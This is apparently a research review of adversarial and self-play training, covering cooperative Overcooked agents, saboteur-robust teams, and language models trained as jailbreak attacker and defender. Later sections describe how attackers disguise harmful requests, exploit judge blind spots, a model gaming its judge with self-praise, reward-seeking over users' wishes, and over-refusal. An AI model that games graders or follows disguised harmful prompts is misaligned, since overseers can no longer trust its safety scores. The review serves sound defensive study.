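Including less skilled versions of the partners in the training pool was essential. Paired with a network that imitated people, the agent's team made 10.6 deliveries a game when the pool included them, but only 4.7 when it contained just the fully trained partners. Paired with untrained partners, the team made 8.6 and 1.0 deliveries respectively. Adding more partners to the pool helped up to about 32.

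In a study with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates people (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred this agent to the other three, though the preference over the one trained with the imitation model was only barely significant (p = 0.047).

A later study gave a different ranking. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 80 people play in two difficult kitchens. In the second, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores with human partners.

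| Partners used in training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi, a pool of agents with incompatible conventions | 57 | 27 |
| MEP, a pool rewarded for varied behaviour | 76 | 64 |
| Imitation of people | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| The same, adapted with human data | 91 | 93 |

The generative model learns from recorded games and can produce new partners that blend the playing styles in them. But even simple imitation of people beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues used only 8 self-play agents in their Fictitious Co-Play pool instead of 32, but that probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, since Strouse and colleagues still got 9.1 deliveries with 8.

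The training partners' aims may matter more. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent that ignored a person's plan to cook tomato soup and spoiled it by adding onions. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the game's score, so none preferred tomatoes.

### Why an ordinary adversary teaches nothing

A pool contains a troublesome partner only if training happened to create one. An adversary could search for such partners deliberately, as the attackers did against KataGo. But suppose an agent can use a near pot or a far pot, and its partner can help or refuse. Both players receive the score shown.

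| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Near pot | 2 | 0 |
| Far pot | 1 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimise the score always refuses to cooperate. The agent then scores 0 with either pot, so it has nothing to learn from, and it may lose its preference for the near pot, which is better with any willing partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own interest in the game.

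Attempts to produce varied partners can also lead to sabotage. Adversarial diversity aims to produce agents with different conventions by training them to score well with themselves and badly with one another. The agents can instead learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and obstruct it. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), tries to prevent this by making it hard for agents to tell which kind of partner they have. In a study where 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi's agents scored higher with people than an expert human partner did.

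Lauffer and colleagues show that hiding the partner's identity is not enough to prevent sabotage. In one of their examples, an agent can switch to an action that is worse whatever its partner does. Switching lowers its score from 1 to 0.9 with its usual partner and from 0 to −1 with a stranger. The diversity objective rewards this switch even though the agent makes a single decision and never observes its partner.

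### Restricting the adversary to rational behaviour

Their remedy is to restrict the adversary to policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner. For example, in a game similar to one of theirs, two cooks choose which direction to go around a ring, and one of them can also block the way.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
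| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Blocking is never a best response, so the restriction rules it out. Going anticlockwise is the best response to an anticlockwise partner, so the adversary may still go anticlockwise against an agent that always goes clockwise. As with the two cars on a narrow road, the agent can toss a coin, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner but gives no more than that with a copy of itself. In a longer game, the agent can instead watch which way its partner goes and follow.

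Requiring the adversary to play a best response to some policy changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because an adversary that minimises the victim's score is already playing a best response to the victim. In a cooperative game, the requirement still allows sabotage if one player can hold the score at zero whatever the other does, for instance by blocking the only supply of dishes. Every policy, including sabotage, is then a best response to that player. Whether the method avoids sabotage therefore also depends on how training works.

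Rational Policy Gradient trains the adversary $\pi_A$ with an extra agent, the manipulator $\pi_M$. To attack a frozen victim $\pi_V$, it looks for

$$\min_{\pi_M} U(\pi_V,\pi_A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_A\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi_M)$$

where $U$ is the shared score and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_M)$ is the set of best responses to the manipulator. The adversary mainly learns to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to turn it into a bad partner for the victim. If the manipulator goes anticlockwise, for example, the adversary learns to do so too, and then collides with a clockwise victim. Each round of training works as follows.

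1. Copy the adversary, and let the copy play with the manipulator.
2. Update the copy's weights $\theta$ to raise their joint score, giving $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi)$, where $\phi$ are the manipulator's weights. This step can be repeated to look further ahead.
3. Let the updated copy play with the victim.
4. Change $\phi$ to lower the victim's score, by calculating how the manipulator's behaviour affected the copy's learning in step 2.
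5. Give the real adversary one ordinary update with the manipulator.

The adversary also gets a small reward for scoring well with the victim. This keeps the adversary from failing merely because the victim is unfamiliar, and discourages sabotage. The manipulator plays no part after training. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to converge to truly rational strategies. The calculation in step 4 is also noisy and needs large batches of games.

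The same device makes five adversarial algorithms usable outside zero-sum games.

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| AP-RPG | finds a rational partner with which a frozen victim scores badly |
| AT-RPG | does the same while the victim keeps learning |
| PAIRED-RPG | trains an agent with partners that cause it high regret, measured against a reference agent |
| PAIRED-A-RPG | finds high-regret partners for a frozen victim |
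| AD-RPG | trains a population to do well with themselves and badly with each other |

### What the restriction achieved

Lauffer and colleagues tested these algorithms on small payoff tables, *Overcooked*, simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, and STORM, in which two agents gather red and green coins and earn a point for presenting the same colour. They compared the algorithms with their unrestricted versions, self-play and CoMeDi.

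In the smallest *Overcooked* kitchen, agents from adversarial diversity scored 240 with their usual partners and 1.25 with each other. CoMeDi's agents scored 220 and 2. Both sets of agents blocked the dish dispenser to stop strangers from finishing a soup, and the scores alone don't distinguish this sabotage from diverse strategies. AD-RPG's agents scored 240 in both cases, so this kitchen probably has little room for incompatible strategies. In STORM, which does have room for them, AD-RPG's agents learned to collect different colours. When two of them met, they first gathered opposite colours and then switched to get a matching coin.

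The experiments also paired agents from separate training runs and different methods. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, AD-RPG's agents adapted to nearly any partner when they were receiving the onions. In the two more complicated kitchens, they also cooperated with each other much better than self-play agents did. In Hanabi, giving self-play a larger entropy bonus made agents from separate runs much more compatible.

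A stricter test froze the trained agents and attacked them in a version of STORM where players can't see their partner's position. The table gives the victim's average score, so higher is better.

| Victim's training | Unrestricted adversary | AP-RPG | PAIRED-A-RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD-RPG | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| AT-RPG | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

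The unrestricted adversary reduces every score to zero by collecting no coins, so the scores don't distinguish robust agents from fragile ones. PAIRED-RPG's agent withstood both restricted attacks. AD-RPG's agent did well in the kitchens but was almost as fragile here as the self-play agent. AP-RPG missed a serious weakness in the self-play agent that PAIRED-A-RPG found, so a failed rational attack is weak evidence of safety.

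AP-RPG did succeed in the smallest kitchen, where it cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The agent had always relied on its partner to move around it clockwise, and the adversary moved anticlockwise.

### A team member with unknown aims

In the two-by-two game, the agent can't do anything about sabotage, so it learns nothing from it. In a larger team, the other members may be able to work around a saboteur. Kazari and Dán's *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (2026) therefore keeps saboteurs in training, along with members that do less damage.

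In their model, at most one member of the team is compromised, and its aim stays the same throughout a game. The others know neither who it is nor what it wants. Because there are infinitely many possible aims, the researchers group adversaries by the harm they do to a reference team. If that team normally scores $V_{\max}$, scores $V_{\min}$ with the worst adversary and scores $V$ with adversary $\rho$, the severity of $\rho$ is

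$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

For example, with scores of 100, 20 and 60, the severity is 0.5. The method, BATPAL, divides severity into four equal bands and searches each band for the adversary that does the most harm to the team being trained. The team learns to cope with all four adversaries. A second network estimates from the game so far who is compromised and how severely, and the team's policy uses that estimate.

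Kazari and Dán prove that, if players can observe the full state, a policy designed for band $k$ of $K$ has a regret of at most $k(V_{\max}-V_{\min})/K$ against any adversary in that band. Regret is therefore low against mild adversaries. The bound doesn't cover the policy that BATPAL trains, which first has to infer the adversary's band.

The BATPAL experiments used four environments, with teams of three to ten agents. The table shows win rates in a StarCraft II battle with five allied units, including win rates under three attacks that none of the methods had trained on. ACT minimises the team's reward, while the two DYN attacks are also designed to look normal.

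| Attack | BATPAL | Best of three other robust methods | Standard training | Team trained on that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| ACT | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| DYN-1 | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| DYN-2 | 71% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

This is good evidence that the defence works against attacks it wasn't trained on, and it barely reduced performance in normal play. However, the methods all appear to have faced the same set of attackers. An attacker trained specifically against the finished BATPAL team might do more damage.

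Without the estimate of who is compromised, the win rate against ACT fell from 72% to 33%. Telling the team the true type during training gave a win rate of only 34%, probably because the team came to rely on categories that don't describe new attackers well.

### From simulated partners to people

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing adversarial training with real people. Its adversary can choose only partners produced by a frozen generative model that was trained on cooperative agents. The adversary looks for partners that do well when paired with themselves but badly with the learner. When it was rewarded only for low scores, it often chose useless partners, such as one that stood still in a corner.

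Forty people played with the resulting agent and five others. It scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in the kitchen with two kinds of soup, but there was no significant difference in the other kitchen. One of the reported p-values is around $10^{-180}$, which is implausible for 40 people playing one game with each agent, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the paper suggests. Still, the 38% gain is some evidence that searching for difficult simulated partners can help an agent play with human ones.

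Lauffer and colleagues report no study with people, so it remains unproven that robustness to rational simulated partners carries over to human ones. People can be slow, want tomato soup when onion soup is easier, and change their approach during a game. About half the participants in the study by Liang and colleagues called themselves *Overcooked* novices, and their scores improved with practice. Adaptable people can also hide an agent's faults by doing the work themselves, so Liang and colleagues collected ratings as well as scores.

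Fictitious Co-Play agents benefited most from practising with untrained and half-trained partners, whose clumsy play is seldom a best response to any competent player. An adversary restricted to rational behaviour would therefore rarely play like these partners, so training with one may leave out the most useful practice.

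## Language models trained as attacker and defender

A zero-sum game fits chatbot safety better than it fits driving or cooking, because someone trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is a real opponent. Developers call a prompt that gets past a model's safety training a jailbreak, and they call the search for such weaknesses red teaming. Usually, testers collect jailbreaks against a finished model and developers then retrain the model on them. Since 2025, researchers have also trained an attacking language model and a defending one together.

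### The red-teaming game

Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, uses one language model as both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of the game as follows.

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt from a public dataset. Half the seeds ask for something harmful, and the other half only resemble such requests.
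2. The attacker rewrites the seed, either to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
4. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. These three decisions set the rewards, and training updates the shared network on both roles.

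Each player reasons in private before it acts. The defender also gets half the seeds unchanged, so that it keeps practising on plain requests.

The defender gains $h$ points for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $r$ for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. The table shows the defender's score when $h$ and $r$ are both 1.

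| Prompt | Answer | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | +2 |
| harmful | harmless, but not a refusal | 0 |
| harmful | harmful | −2 |
| harmless | harmless and helpful | +2 |
| harmless | refusal | 0 |
| harmless | harmful | 0 |

The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent. Without this reward, the attacker could turn every seed into a harmful request, and the defender could learn to refuse everything.

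### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game. In this game, a harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and a safe answer scores at least 0.

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score can be no higher than −1.
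3. The defender could refuse everything and score 0.
4. The defender would then gain by changing its strategy, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

The theorem describes where training would end if it converged, but Liu and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee convergence. The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model samples its answers. For a model that samples, the argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender whose answers to some prompt score +0.5 two times in three and −1 the third time would average 0 and meet that standard.

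The second gap comes from the rewards used in training. If the judge labels a prompt harmless, a refusal scores $h-r$ and a harmful answer scores $r-h$. The proof holds only if the refusal scores higher, which requires $h>r$. With equal weights, as in the table, both score 0. This could matter in practice, because a judge might label a well-disguised harmful request harmless.

### An attacker trained alone repeats itself

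Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender to test whether the attacker needs an opponent that learns. This attacker kept winning but used fewer and fewer kinds of attack. Of 35 known tactics, it used the same one in 86% of its attacks. It returned to requests about disinformation campaigns even when the seeds were about something else. No single tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks.

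An attacker trained as a best response to a frozen defender would be expected to keep using one successful attack, because the gap it exploits never closes. In self-play, the defender learns to stop that attack, which rewards the attacker for finding others.

The self-play attacks were also much harder for the original model to predict, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of novelty. This is weaker evidence of novelty than the count of tactics, because awkward writing is also hard to predict.

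### Safety and capability scores

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, they compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table's first three columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts from three test sets. The fourth shows how often it answered disguised harmless prompts. The last shows its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

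| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with ordinary conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

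Self-play gave safer models than fixed attacks in both comparisons, but those models also refused slightly more harmless prompts. Either kind of safety training on its own made the models much worse at ordinary conversation. Adding examples of the original model's conversations restored this ability but lost some of the safety gain. The biggest gap is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds for training, so the other two columns are better evidence that the defence generalises. On a fourth set of disguised prompts, the two methods with conversation examples scored almost the same, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

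Private reasoning had mixed effects. On this model, self-play without private reasoning or conversation examples was safer than the full method on most tests, and its AlpacaEval score was almost as high. However, Llama 3.1 trained without private reasoning answered only 53% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 94% when trained with the full method.

The refusal figures matter because a model can score very well on safety by refusing almost everything, including harmless requests. Latent adversarial training, an alternative defence that Liu and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1, almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then answered only 0.4% of plainly worded harmless prompts, down from 92%. With Self-RedTeam, the figure was about 95%.

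### Separating the attacker from the defender

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, make two criticisms of Self-RedTeam. One is that the theorem's guarantee also covers a defender that refuses everything. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores above 0, the defender cannot do better than refuse. The attacker cannot reduce the score of a defender that always refuses below 0, so this is an equilibrium. A defender that answers every harmless prompt helpfully and refuses the rest can also be part of an equilibrium, with the same score of 0. We therefore can't tell from convergence alone which of the two defenders training has produced.

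This objection is right about the simplified game but matters less for the trained system, which keeps supplying harmless prompts and penalises refusing them. Self-RedTeam's models continued to answer nearly all of these prompts.

The other criticism concerns the shared weights. Let $J_A$ and $J_D$ be the objectives of the attacker and the defender, and $\theta$ the weights they share. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to improve the defender, the attacker's objective changes to approximately

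$$J_A(\theta)+\eta\,\langle\nabla J_A(\theta),\nabla J_D(\theta)\rangle$$

The last term measures how far the two directions of improvement agree. If they conflict, each step that strengthens the defender also makes the same network worse at attacking, so the defender faces weaker attacks. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training settles into a kind of self-consistency, where the model avoids writing prompts it can already handle and stops looking for stronger ones. The algebra allows this effect but does not determine its size. A large network given different instructions for each role might keep the two skills largely separate. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one set of weights for both roles, presents the conflict as an advantage because it forces the model to become good at both.

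The remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a weight matrix $W$ in the frozen model, the two roles use

$$W+B_A C_A \quad\text{and}\quad W+B_D C_D$$

where $B$ and $C$ are thin matrices with few entries, and training changes only these. A step that improves the defender leaves the attacker's adapter untouched. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapters add less than 2% to the number of weights.

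The new attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's. Against the original 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, they succeeded in 35% and 24% of 100 attempts, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. La Malfa and colleagues then tested each method's attackers against the other's defenders. The new attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, but this doesn't follow, because the new attackers had also done better against the original models. Testing both defenders against the same attacker would show whether one is more permissive.

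On standard tests, the defender's advantage shrinks as the model grows. The table shows how often disguised harmful prompts succeeded. La Malfa and colleagues ran their own tests, and their figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Test and model size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, 3 billion | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| WildGuardTest, 7 billion | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
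| WildGuardTest, 14 billion | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| HarmBench, 3 billion | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| HarmBench, 7 billion | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| HarmBench, 14 billion | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam was safer on five of the seven tests of harmful prompts. Separate adapters preserved reasoning better in the smallest model, with an average accuracy of 74% on reasoning tests, compared with 67% for Self-RedTeam and 75% for the original model. The paper also claims that the adapters reduce unnecessary refusals, but it gives two different figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, one slightly above Self-RedTeam's and the other slightly below.

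The comparison also changes two things, since Self-RedTeam shares weights between the roles and retrains all of them. Freezing most of a small model's weights might protect its reasoning even if the roles aren't trained separately. Training a single adapter for both roles would test this. The results support the claim that training the roles separately makes small models stronger attackers, but they don't yet show that sharing weights limits a large defender.

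### The judge's blind spots

The two players compete over the judge's verdict regardless of the architecture. The equilibrium theorem therefore guarantees answers that the judge labels safe, which may not actually be safe.

If the judge fails to recognise some kind of harmful answer, an attacker that elicits one gets no credit and moves on to other prompts. The defender is not penalised, so nothing discourages it from answering that way again. More self-play then makes the weakness less likely to be found, because the attacker has learned to avoid it. If the judge instead labels safe answers on some subject as harmful, the attacker can win by provoking them, and the defender can learn to refuse questions on that subject. In both cases the players are adapting to the judge, and their scores would look normal.

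Models can also learn to influence a judge directly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model trained to simulate software environments could raise its score by adding praise for its own output. The remedy was to base part of the reward on fixed rules that praise cannot affect. It is much harder to write such a rule for whether an answer would help someone cause harm.

Liu and colleagues offer three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's improvement is real. A model they trained with another judge, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 measures than the model trained with WildGuard. Other judges also rated Self-RedTeam as safer against attacks that adapt to their target. Finally, Self-RedTeam improved on four test sets whose prompts have fixed labels, so no judge has to decide which prompts are harmful.

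Together these make it unlikely that the model merely learned WildGuard's quirks. They are weaker evidence against mistakes that most judges share, and such mistakes are quite possible if the judges learned from similar examples. Labels on the prompts don't solve this problem, since something still has to decide which answers count as refusals. Expert human readers could check a sample of the answers that every automatic judge passed.

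### Collapse when bad tasks enter training

Self-play in language models often collapses. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and described collapse as the default when either the filtering of training data or the link between rewards and reality fails. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two separately and found that the filtering mattered much more.

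One game has a proposer and a solver in place of an attacker and a defender. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. One model with 4 billion parameters plays both roles. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. A filter admits a task to the training pool only if the program executes and prints the same output on two runs.

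The researchers rewarded the solver either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with itself. In the second version, the solver answered each task 16 times, and each answer's reward was the share of the 16 that agreed with it. They also varied whether the proposer's reward used the true output or the output the proposer claimed. The solver's accuracy started at about 14%, and the table shows its final accuracy.

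| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward based on | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | 71% | 0.2% |
| true output | claimed output | – | 0.6% |
| agreement | true output | 67% | 0.2% |
| agreement | claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |

With the filter, even a solver that never learned the true outputs improved greatly. Without it, every version collapsed.

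The two rewards failed for different reasons. Under the agreement reward, 16 identical wrong answers all earn the maximum score of 1. The training method compares each answer with the average of its group, so when all the scores are equal, learning stops. Under the true-output reward, some programs' output varied from run to run, which left the solver with no right answer to learn. Pu and colleagues confirmed the distinction with a small artificial language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. In that language, without the filter, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, and those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%.

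When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the collapse faster. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that better rewards will solve the problem. Pu and colleagues think the collapse was faster because a proposer with this access writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver can more easily reach a false consensus.

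Accuracy also collapsed with little warning. It was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad tasks, but 0.4% at 40%. The gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks had already widened at 5%. Even with the strict filter, the solver eventually stopped improving, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the shortage was of new tasks of suitable difficulty for the solver. Drawing tasks from outside the model could help. *SPICE* (2025) has a challenger write its questions from a large collection of documents, and reports better reasoning than self-play without such a source.

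The Python filter works because running a program shows what it prints. A red-teaming game has no equivalent test for harm. Self-RedTeam has partial substitutes: seeds that the dataset already labels as harmful or harmless, the reward for preserving their intent, and a judge that stays fixed during training. These may explain why it stayed stable, and removing them one at a time would test that.

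### From simple games to mathematics

Another way to avoid an unreliable judge is to play games whose rules decide the winner. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of problems in mathematics and general reasoning. (Bo Liu led this work, and Mickel Liu led Self-RedTeam.) The games contain no mathematics problems, so any improvement on those must come from transfer.

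One network plays both sides, but the sides may have unequal chances. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and role $p$, and learns from the difference

$$A=R-b_{G,p}$$

where $R$ is the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the first player averages 0.4, a win in that role counts as only 0.6. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning before they moved. Their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

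The table gives average scores over the eight tests. The middle column shows models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

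Self-play beat imitation for every model. The gains were 8 to 10 points for the first three, which are base models without the usual training to follow instructions, and 1 to 2 points for the other two. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games did. Since a three-card game is unlikely to teach much mathematics, self-play seems more likely to have brought out careful reasoning that the base models were already capable of and the other two already used.

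Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest instead that specific skills carry over from games to mathematics. They used another model to classify the written reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but 28% of solutions. These results are consistent with their account, but also with a general increase in careful reasoning.

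They also trained models against fixed opponents, which helped less. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model's win rate against its recent copies stayed just above 50%. The researchers interpreted this as the first model learning to exploit a static opponent, while self-play kept the games challenging. By the Elo argument, however, the difference is small, because a 62.5% win rate gives a learning signal of $0.625\times0.375\approx0.23$, compared with 0.25 for an even match. If the fixed opponent held the model back, a lack of variety is a better explanation than a lack of difficulty. A steady 50% win rate also doesn't prove that a model is improving, as the Paint Wars agents showed.

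No one appears to have published an independent replication of SPIRAL or a direct challenge to it. Useful comparisons would include more models that already reason well, and base models trained by reinforcement learning on a simple task without an opponent. SPIRAL does not show whether its players are hard to exploit, because the researchers did not train an adversary against a finished player.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

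Varied training is supposed to produce strategies that work in more than one environment, and SPIRAL's gains are an example. Another such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits, including misaligned ones, more common during reinforcement learning. Variety may itself be such a pressure, because more varied training with the same total computing could favour strategies that work across environments, which can include seeking reward.

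Suppose a model trains for 1,000 updates, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. If a trick works on only one kind, the model practises it in 100 updates, or in ten if there are a hundred kinds. But the model could use all 1,000 updates to practise guessing what the grader will reward, however many kinds of task there are, provided that what it learns on one task carries over to the others. The same is true of sincerely trying to do each task well, so variety alone doesn't favour either approach. They differ where the grader is wrong, because there only guessing what it will reward scores well.

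In a red-teaming game, a reward-seeking defender would refuse any request if it expected the judge to penalise the answer. It would behave like a defender that avoids harm until avoiding penalties and avoiding harm required different responses, and its failure then would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Adding judges that make different mistakes might distinguish the two defenders, but adding more attacks would not if the same judge scored them all.

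The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model, saved at different stages of training, that their grader would reward one thing and some other authority, such as their users, wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how it was trained, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

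### Attacks on finished defenders

In Go, attackers succeeded again after each repair, so the most useful evidence about a defended language model comes from attacks on its final version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's models against three automated attack methods that were not used in training and that adapt their prompts to the target. The first plans a conversation over several turns, the second repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, and the third uses optimisation to search for an effective prompt. The table shows how often each method succeeded against the original and defended models.

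| Model size | Several turns | Repeated rewriting | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

The defended models did better in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that they had learned more than how to stop their training partner. They remained easy to beat in conversations of several turns. The training game lasts only one turn, so even a perfect equilibrium would offer no guarantee in a longer conversation. The comparison leaves out the model trained on fixed attacks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from self-play.

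These methods adapt their prompts, but unlike the attacks on KataGo, they don't train an attacker's weights against the finished defender. The cross-play matches of La Malfa and colleagues didn't either, because their attackers had trained against a different defender. No one appears to have run that test on either system. Liu and colleagues have already trained an attacker against a frozen model, and showed that the attacker repeats itself. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on four graphics processors, so applying the same procedure to the finished defender should take little compute. Since such an attacker tends to settle on one tactic, several runs from different starting points would be more informative than a single long one.
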